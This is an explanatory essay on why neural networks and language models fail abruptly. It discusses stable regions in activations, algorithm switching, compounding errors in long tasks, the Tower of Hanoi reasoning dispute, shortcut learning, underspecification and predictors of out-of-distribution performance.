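Suppose a classifier's only input is a picture's brightness x, from 0 to 1, and its scores for the two labels are

cat(x) = 2

dog(x) = x + 9 ReLU(x − 0.5)

The only region boundary is at 0.5, where the slope of the dog score rises from 1 to 10. The usual way of turning two scores into probabilities gives "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(cat − dog)).

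| Brightness | Dog score | Probability of "dog" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 18% | cat |
| 0.51 | 0.60 | 20% | cat |
| 0.64 | 1.90 | 47.5% | cat |
| 0.66 | 2.10 | 52.5% | dog |

Crossing the region boundary changes almost nothing. The answer flips at 0.65, in the middle of a linear region, because the two scores are equal there. The probability moves by only five percentage points between 0.64 and 0.66, but the answer changes abruptly because the rule that picks the highest score is not continuous.

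The region boundary still matters because the slope becomes steeper there. If the slope had stayed at 1, the dog score would not have reached 2 at any brightness up to 1. If it had risen to 1,000 instead of 10, the answer would have flipped at 0.5015, so close to the region boundary that nobody testing the classifier could have told the two apart. A deep network can have very steep slopes even if no single layer does, because the slopes of successive layers multiply. If each of 20 layers doubles a small difference, the whole network magnifies it about a million times.

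A language model's output can also jump because the model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model that always picks the most likely token may write "54" after "7 × 8 =" because 54 scored slightly higher than 56, and everything it calculates afterwards starts from 54. If the model instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, its error rate over many attempts changes smoothly with those probabilities, although any single attempt is either right or wrong.

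Continuity also guarantees less for text than for images. There is no gradual path from "$5" to "5 dollars", so even the smallest change of wording moves the network's activations by some distance, possibly a large one. The continuity argument therefore rules out region boundaries as a cause of jumps in the output. It does not settle whether language models have places where the output changes very steeply, or whether those places cause mistakes.

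### Stable regions in language models

Because activations, unlike words, can be changed gradually, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, could look for places where a small change in early activations causes a large change in later ones. They tested language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the activations A and B that two prompts produced after the first layer, at the last token. They then reran the first prompt, replacing A with the blend A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the activations after the last layer moved.

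If the model responded evenly, this distance would rise in a straight line. But when the researchers blended one prompt into another with a different continuation, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They call the flat stretches *stable regions*. This happened with "The house at the end of the street was very", which leads to "quiet", and "The house at the end of the street was in", which leads to "a". The line was nearly straight when the prompts were close in meaning, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust".

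Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while untrained networks responded almost evenly. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Google's Gemma.

They also counted how many gates in the last layer changed sign during a blend. Gates are units that scale a signal up or down, and counting their sign changes is the closest equivalent in these models to counting region boundaries. Hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign while the output jumped only once, so nearly all of these changes had no visible effect on their own. Region boundaries are evidently far too common to explain rare failures.

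Behavior does change abruptly at the boundaries of stable regions, but Janiak and colleagues were not studying mistakes. The jump in their example separates two prompts that should have different continuations. Within a stable region, small disturbances leave the output unchanged, as Freeborn's robustness condition requires. A stable region does harm only if its boundary is in the wrong place, for example between two wordings of the same arithmetic problem.

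Later papers find similar structure but differ on its purpose. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) measures where a model's layers push nearby activations apart and where they squeeze them together. The layers tend to separate groups of naturally occurring activations, whereas artificial activations mostly share one basin. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that the flat stretches could come from a more general learned robustness, or from a mechanism that returns slightly unnatural activations to the model's normal range, rather than from error correction. Under any of these explanations, the flat stretches protect the answer from small disturbances.

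### Switching between algorithms

A network's output can jump without a change in its procedure, so to find a mechanism boundary, researchers need to know which procedures the network might be using. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) designed a task simple enough for them to identify the possible procedures. *In-context learning* is the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without a change to the network's parameters.

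They trained two-layer transformers to continue random sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from a *Markov chain*, a table that gives the probability of every next symbol given the current one. The training data used a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains. A network could predict the next symbol by recalling the training chains that best matched the sequence so far, or by working out the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either way, it could rely on how often each symbol appeared or on which symbol followed which, so there were four possible algorithms.

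Two tests distinguished them. The first shuffled each sequence, which removes the information about which symbol follows which but preserves how often each one appears, so it should affect only a network that uses the order. The second gave the network sequences from an unfamiliar chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to a new random set. If they were, the network was recalling.

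The dominant algorithm depended on the number of training chains, the length of training and the length of the sequence in the prompt. Some switches between algorithms were abrupt. With 128 training chains, one network became good at unfamiliar chains after about 600 training steps, when it began to use the prompt to work out which symbol followed which. With further training, it slowly got worse at them again. Park and colleagues attribute such reversals to the return of recall, which lowers the training loss because it does better on the training chains. Similarly, a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it learned to work out the probabilities from the prompt, presumably because a larger network can memorize more chains.

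Park and colleagues found that a weighted average of the four algorithms matched each network's output almost perfectly. They estimated the weights using only familiar chains, on which performance changed smoothly during training, and used them to predict correctly when performance on unfamiliar chains would improve and decline. This successful prediction is better evidence for a mechanism boundary than a sudden drop in a score would be.

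The weighted average also means that the boundary between mechanisms can be blurred. Near a switch, two algorithms may both contribute to the same prediction, with one gradually replacing the other. Most of these switches happened during training or between networks trained on different data. Of these factors, only prompt length can change while someone is using a finished network. The same method would also be hard to apply to most of what a large language model does, because there is no short list of candidate algorithms.

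### Tracing a failure through the layers

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, looked for the internal causes of mistakes in ordinary language models. They rewrote 677 school-level word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection, without changing the answers. In 341 they changed the characters' names, and in 336 they changed the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a *flip* whenever a model solved the original problem but not the rewritten one.

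To locate the failures, they took 60 flips from each model and used *activation patching*, which means running the model on the rewritten problem but replacing some activations at one layer with those from its successful run on the original. If this restores the right answer, whatever went wrong must have passed through the replaced activations.

| Model | Flips after new names | Flips after new number formats | Answers restored by patching | Best repair |
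|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

The researchers also compared the original and rewritten problems layer by layer, by reading off which token each layer would predict if it were the last. In Mistral, the predictions first differed at layer 9 on average when the answer flipped, and between layers 11 and 12 when it did not. The difference between the two runs then grew. It was about 1.7 times as large in flipped pairs as in stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large by the last layer. This looks like the multiplication of slopes described above, rather than a single step at a boundary. The researchers' measure of this growth only roughly predicts which problems will fail. Given one flipped pair and one stable pair, it would identify the flipped one 68%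 of the time in Mistral, its best case, compared with 50% for guessing.

The repairs fixed few of the failures. The most successful used a *steering vector*, the average difference between a model's activations for original and rewritten problems. Adding this vector to Llama's activations recovered 27 of its 222 failures. Retraining three of Llama's early layers recovered 25. An attempt to edit Qwen's weights directly did slightly more harm than good.

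Patching repaired 43 of 60 failures, while steering repaired 27 of 222. Patching uses activations from a successful run of the same problem, whereas a steering vector applies one correction to every problem. Han and colleagues call Llama's failures "localized", and the patching result supports that, but the correction needed seems to differ from one problem to another. If most of the failures came from crossing one shared boundary, a single correction in the opposite direction should have repaired more of them.

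Another result from Han and colleagues suggests that in many failures the wrong answer scored only slightly higher than the right one. They switched off one component of a layer at a time. Switching off the part that processes each token separately restored the right answer in 46 of Llama's 60 failures, and on average this worked in about five different layers. They conclude that those components were contributing to the error. But if switching off any one of several components can restore the right answer, the two scores may simply have been so close that almost any disturbance could change the answer.

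The flip rates count only answers that changed from right to wrong. If nearly as many changed from wrong to right, the models would be erratic, but rewording would not make the problems much harder for them. All three models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024. Han and colleagues leave open whether larger models fail in the same way, so the flip rates may not describe the leading models of 2026.

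### Sharp drops without a boundary

A score can drop sharply without any sharp boundary in the network, for instance when answers are scored as all or nothing. In the earlier example of hundred-digit sums, random slips in 1% of columns left only about 37% of the answers perfect. With slips in 2% of columns, 13% would be perfect, and with slips in 5%, only 0.6% would be. Over that same range, the share of correct columns falls by only four percentage points.

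The other explanation is that small errors compound. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a model that gets each step of a task right with probability p and never corrects its mistakes. Its chance of completing t steps is p^t. At 99.9% per step, that is 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and 5% for 3,000. The number of steps at which success falls to one half is

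H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. One model can therefore seem to fail suddenly while another continues for ten times as many steps, even though both follow the same procedure and their accuracy per step differs by less than one percentage point.

The two explanations use the same formula but describe different situations. If a model copies out a long number and gets one digit wrong, the other digits are still right, and marking each digit separately removes the sharp drop in the score. But if it makes a mistake in a running total, every later total is wrong too, so the failure is real and the final answer is wrong however it is marked.

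Sinha and colleagues tested compounding on this kind of task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total, so the models didn't need a plan or any outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

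However, accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation grew longer, and the researchers found two causes by editing the record of the model's earlier answers. When the record contained only correct answers, later turns were still somewhat less accurate than early ones, although this decline nearly disappeared in the largest models. Wrong answers in the record lowered accuracy further, and larger models were just as susceptible. Models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier wrong answers.

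When a model's early errors cause later ones, it can do well up to some point and badly after it, which can look like the boundary of a regime. But this process can't explain the first mistake, because no errors came before it. It therefore can't explain failures on tests that count only flawless runs, since a run fails those tests at its first mistake.

Reasoning let models complete far more steps in a single response. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make roughly one error in 10,000 steps and Claude one in 2,000, so a tiny difference per step can look like a large difference in ability. Both models are from 2025, so these figures are not the limits of current systems.

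### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute about a sharp failure began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at Apple, tested reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. The models solved small versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Close to that size, they also began to reason less, although they had room to reason more. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

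Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the collapse was mostly due to how the researchers had set up and marked the tests. Some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river by boat without breaking a rule about who may be left together, and there is no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Lawsen also pointed to outputs with a note that a long list of moves was being cut short, and argued that automatic marking couldn't distinguish this from being unable to continue. When he asked for a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

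Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. But they noted that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A model that stopped early would leave its list unfinished, not make an illegal move so soon. By Lawsen's own estimate, the output limit was large enough for solutions with at least 12 disks. A correct program isn't decisive evidence either, since programs for this puzzle are common and a model may have memorized one.

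Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still had trouble at around eight disks. The output limit is therefore an unlikely explanation, but compounding errors could still be the cause, because each request started from wherever the last one had ended.

Compounding errors fit much of the evidence on the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so with a constant error rate per move, it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 80% of the time with seven disks would succeed 64% of the time with eight, 41% with nine, 17% with ten and 3% with eleven. This decline looks like a collapse when plotted against the number of disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with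 nine. An error rate of about 0.7% per move would produce success rates of 18% with eight disks and 3% with nine.

Shojaee and colleagues have two replies. First, R1 still collapsed when they made it always pick the most likely token, so random sampling can't be the main cause. That is correct, but a model can also make mistakes because the wrong token is the most likely one, and those mistakes compound in the same way. Second, giving models the solution method in the prompt didn't help. They see this as a failure to follow logical steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude instead that the models already had the plan and made mistakes in carrying it out. If so, repeating the plan in the prompt would make little difference.

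*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of this kind of failure. A small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves with seven disks and then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It made 40 more invalid moves and then wrote that it had finished.

Other results don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. If every move carried the same risk, the first error should come at about the same point in both. Chance can produce such a difference in a single pair of runs, because at 1% per move about two runs in five go wrong before move 50. Chance is a less likely explanation if the figures are averages over the 25 attempts at each size. The model may have approached the larger puzzle differently, perhaps by working out fewer of the moves in advance, which would also fit the decline in reasoning. Such a switch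 of procedure might be visible in the text the model writes, without looking inside the network.

The River Crossing results are clearer evidence that length is not the only cause. Claude failed at about the fourth move of the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini could solve the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The smaller puzzles leave far fewer safe moves, so each step is harder to get right. A model can therefore fail early without any boundary inside the network, and before errors have had much chance to compound.

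### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results when researchers do more than count perfect answers.

| Test | All-or-nothing scoring | Compounding errors | Mechanism boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every step separately | The cliff becomes a gentle decline | Steps are right until the first error, after which the state is wrong | Accuracy falls at a particular kind of step or size of problem |
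| Correct the state and let the model continue | Accuracy per step stays the same | The model recovers | The model fails again at the same kind of step |
| Lengthen the task using the same kind of step | Fewer perfect answers, but the same accuracy per step | The logarithm of the success rate falls in proportion to length | Little change until the model switches procedure |
| Compare the internal procedure before and after the drop | No change | No change | The procedure changes where accuracy falls |

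The third test needs only scores that researchers usually already have. In the Tower of Hanoi example, a constant error rate lowers success from 80% to 64% to 41%. If success fell from 80% to 64% to 2% instead, a constant error rate could not fully explain the drop. The cause would not necessarily be a boundary inside the network, since a model that started writing less would produce the same pattern.

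The explanations can also be true together. Suppose a model switches to a worse procedure for large numbers, and its error rate per step rises from 0.1% to 1%. The change would be hard to detect by testing single steps. But on a 100-step task where an answer counts as correct only if every step is right, the errors would compound and the success rate would fall from 90% to 37%. A mechanism boundary may therefore be hard to see in short tasks but show up as a large drop in accuracy in long ones.

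Only the last test in the table can identify a mechanism boundary directly, and even a change of procedure where the failure begins might be a coincidence. Researchers would have to show that the change causes the failure, for example by patching in activations that keep the earlier procedure running and checking whether the model answers correctly again. Shojaee and colleagues could reach most of their models only through the developers' interfaces, which don't expose activations. But they ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own servers, so its collapse between seven and nine disks would be a practical case to test.

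## What happens when the data change

A network can fail without switching procedures if it keeps applying the same rule it learned in training after the data have changed so that the rule no longer works.

### Rules that work for the wrong reason

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that many puzzling failures of neural networks come from shortcuts, which are rules that work well on new data from the same source as the training data but badly on data that differ systematically. One of their examples is a classifier that recognizes cows in pastures but not on a beach, because it has learned to look for grass.

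Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels, with equal numbers of each. The background, grass or sand, gives the right label for 95% of the training photographs. The animal's shape gives the right label for only 90%, because some animals are partly hidden. If the network can use only one of these cues, training will favor the background because it gives a lower loss.

A real network can use both cues, but this helps less than one might expect. The background is right 19 times for every time it is wrong, and the shape 9 times. If their errors are independent, the odds favor the background by 19 to 9 when the two disagree, so the best decision is always to follow the background. The shape then affects only how confident the network is.

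| Photographs | Grass rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same association as in training | 95% | 90% |
| Background unrelated to the animal | 50% | 90% |
| Association reversed | 5% | 90% |

A network that weighs both cues in this way gives the same answers as the grass rule in every row, although it has information about shape that would have given the right answer. Adding a weaker cue can change this. If the texture of the coat independently gives the right label for 80% of photographs, shape and texture together can outweigh the background by 36 to 19. Accuracy on photographs like those in training, which is what an ordinary test measures, rises only from 95% to about 97%, but accuracy with the association reversed rises from 5% to about 73%.

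Unlike memorization, a shortcut such as the grass rule also works on new photographs from the same pasture. It also differs from random error. A network that made random mistakes on 5% of photographs would still score 95% after the association reversed, and its mistakes would fall on all kinds of photographs. The grass rule gets every cow on grass right and every cow on sand wrong. A researcher can therefore detect the shortcut by scoring the two groups separately, but only if she thinks to check for grass and has enough photographs of cows on sand.

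It can be hard to recognize which cue a network relies on when the cue is less obvious. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. They also describe rats that seemed to distinguish colors in a maze but were smelling the paint.

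Language models can learn shortcuts too. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which transformers learned to solve simple reasoning problems. The networks could represent a correct procedure, and they answered new problems from the training distribution perfectly. But they did no better than chance on problems from another distribution, even though these problems were not designed to make the networks fail.

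These were research models trained on one narrow task, so we can't infer from the result how often today's chatbots fail. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, 2026) surveys a wide range of failures in language models and their causes, which suggests that the problem persists. But a survey of failures can't show how common they are in the newest models.

### When the data do not choose

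In the cow example, the training data favored the wrong rule. Training data can also fit several rules equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location, and did no better than guessing when location was no longer informative.

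*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on data from other distributions, and nothing in the training or the usual test determines which one the pipeline returns.

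They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. An infected person infects β others per day at first and remains infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, and a forecaster can estimate only this rate from the data. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2. In the first case, each infected person initially infects three others in total, and about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. In the second, each infects 1.4 others, and the peak is under 5%. Both versions fit the early data equally well, so a forecaster can't choose between them by comparing their fit to those data.

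To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and other random choices in training. They also tested 30 versions of a larger model, BiT. These versions shared the same initial training on a much bigger collection of images but differed in how their final training on ImageNet began. ObjectNet, one of the tests in the table, shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The spread is the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points.

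| Test | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Strongly altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies differed about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their accuracy on ordinary images was also of little use for predicting which copies would do best on corrupted images.

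However, pixelation lowered the average by 56 points, while the choice of seed typically changed the result by only two or three. Underspecification explains why the copies differ, but not why all 50 do badly. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases like the cow example, where the better rule scores lower on the training distribution. There, a developer would have to give up five points of ordinary accuracy to replace the grass rule with the shape rule. In an underspecified case, the developer would lose no ordinary accuracy by switching to the better model, but would need another test to find it.

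Such a test may require data that the developers don't have. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, varying only the random start of the final training. Their results varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Two versions assigned equally realistic probabilities on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed on the fifth.

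The researchers found a similar effect in language. They produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them agreed closely with human judgments, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But they varied widely in how closely their associations of professions with men or women matched employment statistics, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. BERT is now very old, and repeating the whole experiment on a leading model of 2026 would require training that model several times.

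These experiments support Freeborn's availability claim more directly than the random-label experiments, because the labels are real and training reached different solutions. They don't show that any solution is a patchwork, because two networks could each have a unified rule and still differ, as the two versions of the epidemic model do.

### What fills the gap

When the training data fit more than one rule, the network's design and training procedure determine how it generalizes. Gary Marcus gave a simple example in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). He trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers, using ten input units, one for each digit, ten hidden units and ten output units. It easily learned to copy all 1,024 possible inputs when he trained it on all of them. When he trained it only on even numbers, it learned to copy those but failed on odd ones, responding to a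 string of ones with a string that ended in 0. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples didn't help.

This happens because training changes each weight in proportion to the value of the input it carries. The last input was 0 in every example, so the weights leading from it kept their random starting values. The last output unit learned to return 0 whatever the other digits were. The network learned to copy the other nine digits, but that didn't teach the last output unit to copy, because each output unit has its own weights.

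Marcus accepts that the network's answer is consistent with its training, in which the last digit was never 1, but argues that people draw a different conclusion from the same examples. The failure also depends on how the inputs are encoded. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) studied whether networks can learn to recognize that two symbols are the same. The networks could not extend the rule to new symbols when each symbol had its own unit, and only partly succeeded when each symbol was a pattern across several shared units.

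Architecture matters as well. A network that applied one set of weights to every digit could learn copying from the first nine and use it on the tenth. Geirhos and colleagues similarly point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, could not have learned the location rule for the stars and moons.

Marcus thinks large language models have inherited the problem. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Hoffmann, he says that neural networks are good at interpolating functions but not very good at extrapolating them. He cites the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing results as support in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. More recently, in *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, he argued that a new review showed the failures are still widespread after close to a trillion dollars of spending.

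The 1998 result is secure for the network he tested, because we know exactly why that network failed. It is less certain that the result extends to language models. Transformers apply the same weights at every position in a text, so they don't have that particular weakness. Compounding errors could explain much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-6 Astra did almost perfectly on unfamiliar puzzle games when its software preserved its reasoning. If we explain that success by saying the games resembled something in its training, the claim that networks fail outside their training distribution becomes very hard to test.

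### Straight lines and constant guesses

A plain ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so if an input keeps moving in one direction, the output must eventually follow a straight line. The last bend could be very far from the training data, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that training makes the output nearly straight much sooner.

Their theorem considers a point tv, at a distance t from the origin in the direction v. As t grows, moving a further step h in the same direction changes the output f by an amount that approaches a fixed multiple of h:

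f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β_v h

Here β_v is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the network's slope and β_v shrinks at least as fast as 1/t as the input moves farther out. The proof covers only infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in infinitely small steps. But Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and a straight line fitted the networks' outputs almost perfectly just outside the range of the training data.

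A trained ReLU network will therefore behave much like the hand-built squaring function, which was accurate between 0 and 1 and then continued in a straight line. In the experiments, networks could not extend quadratic, cosine or square-root functions beyond their training data. They could extend linear functions, but only if the training examples covered every direction from the origin. They did much worse if some inputs were always positive in training, or if one always had the same value. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be one reason misleading correlations do harm. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data contain no examples in the direction of camels on grass.

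Designers can avoid the limitation by building the right nonlinear function into the network. Two-layer networks whose activation function squares its input could extend a quadratic function, but four-layer ones could not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. The same idea helps with finding shortest routes. The shortest route to a town can be found by adding the best route to each neighboring town to the road from there, then picking the smallest total. If the network's architecture already picks the minimum, the trained part only has to learn to add two lengths, which is a linear task. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed this way could handle larger maps and unfamiliar road lengths. As with Freeborn's built-in ellipse for Mars, though, some of this success is due to the designer.

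Photographs that differ from the training data usually don't have larger pixel values. A blurred picture, for example, has the same range of values as a sharp one. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as such inputs became less like the training data, the predictions often drifted toward a constant close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. If 80% of the skin lesions in the training data were harmless, that guess would be an 80% probability that any lesion is harmless. The researchers saw this drift on eight datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers.

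This contradicts the common belief that networks make wild and overconfident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Developers can use this behavior by designing a system so that the constant guess leads to a cautious action, such as sending the patient to a specialist. But it offers little protection against shortcuts. A photograph of a cow on a beach may be clear, with sand that strongly suggests a camel. In the earlier example, a network that weighed background and shape correctly for its training data would call the cow a camel with 68% confidence, while one that looked only at the background would do so with 95% confidence.

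### Accuracy on the line

For many changes in the data, a network's ordinary test score is a good guide to how it will perform on the changed data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on ordinary and shifted test data, and found that the two accuracies were strongly correlated and often lay close to a straight line. This held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, and across different architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. These results count against the idea that networks are collections of pieces that break in unpredictable places, because ordinary test scores should then be a poor guide.

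Models can follow the line and still lose accuracy when the data shift. Suppose one model scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 60% on shifted ones, while another scores 90% and 75%. Both get worse, but we can predict that a third model scoring 85% on ordinary photographs will score about 67% or 68% on shifted ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extends the idea to how often pairs of models agree. Measuring agreement doesn't require the correct answers, so it can help estimate accuracy on unlabeled shifted data.

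This is good evidence against the view that networks generally fail without warning when the data change. It is weaker evidence against fracture, because accuracy is an average. If a network fails completely on a rare kind of photograph that makes up 1% of the test, its accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, and it will still seem to be on the line.

The line is also compatible with the differences D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of the same network. Miller and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracy varied widely, while the 50 copies had almost identical ordinary scores. A line can predict that a much better model will do better on shifted data but be useless for choosing between models that differ by a tenth of a point. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for images of tissue from different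 hospitals.

Models with higher accuracy on ordinary data can do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features together can be enough to cause this. The paper proves that a linear classifier's error on shifted data must be large when the noise and the irrelevant features meet certain conditions. It also finds that shortcuts can contribute by overshadowing the more complex features that the network ought to use.

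The cow example gives a simple case of a reversed line, though without the noise. If each network in a series follows the background on some share g of photographs, chosen at random, and the shape on the rest, its accuracy is 90 + 5g percent on ordinary photographs and 90 − 85g percent when the association is reversed. The points lie exactly on a line, but accuracy on the reversed photographs falls by 17 percentage points for each point gained on ordinary ones. Choosing the network with the best ordinary score would therefore mean choosing the one that fails most often on the reversed photographs.

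A developer who knows only the ordinary scores can't tell whether models with higher scores will do better or worse in the new setting. Testing on data from that setting would answer the question, but those data may not exist yet.

### Predicting failure from the inside

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs that require only ordinary data. They compare this to measuring cholesterol, which can indicate a risk of heart disease even if the doctor doesn't know the full mechanism. They take their measurements from the activations in the layer just before the output. Each photograph is a point in the space of these activations, so the photographs of dogs form one cloud and those of cats another.

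Two properties of these clouds turned out to be informative. *Effective dimension*, D, is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies, giving more weight to the points that matter for separating it from others. *Effective utility*, Ψ, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds wastefully. Collapsing every cloud to a single point would bring it close to 0. The two are related by a formula for how easily flat boundaries can separate the classes:

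N = PD / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of classes, and R measures how spread out each cloud is. N is the number of randomly chosen dimensions in which the classes can still be separated at least half the time, so a smaller N means the classes are easier to separate. Halving D, the dimension of the clouds, halves N. Compressing the clouds into fewer dimensions therefore helps separate the classes the network trains on, which fits Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that better models needed fewer dimensions.

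Chou and colleagues found that too much compression predicts poor performance on new classes. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds for each. All the networks classified more than 99% of their training images and between 88% and 95% of the test images correctly. They then froze each network, trained a probe on its activations to recognize the classes in another dataset, such as CIFAR-100, and used the probe's accuracy to measure how useful the network's features were for the new classes.

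The conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives the correlations between this accuracy and two measurements on the original data. A value of 1 would be a perfect positive correlation.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

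Effective dimension was the better predictor for every network, possibly because a heavily compressed network keeps only what it needs to separate its ten original classes and discards details that would help with other classes. Chou and colleagues connect this to shortcut learning but leave the question of a rigorous link to future work.

Chou and colleagues next tried the method on published models. PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers two sets of trained weights for each of 20 image architectures. The second set is always more accurate on ImageNet, but effective dimension and utility favored the first for most of the architectures. The researchers tested these predictions on nine other image collections, including photographs of flowers, cars and aircraft. The geometric measurements correctly predicted which set of weights would do better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. The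 researchers report that choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

That contrast makes the method look better than it is. Always choosing the first set of weights, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the same 126 cases, or 67%. Using the geometry improved on this only by correctly selecting the second set for one architecture. The controlled experiments on CIFAR-10 are therefore stronger evidence than the test on published models.

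The method predicts the accuracy of a probe trained on labeled examples of the new classes. That accuracy measures how well the network's features can be reused, not whether the original network would give wrong answers in a new setting. When Chou and colleagues kept the original classes and corrupted the images instead, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one. High dimension alone isn't a good sign, because untrained networks have it too. Comparing dimension makes sense only between trained networks that do about equally well on their original task.

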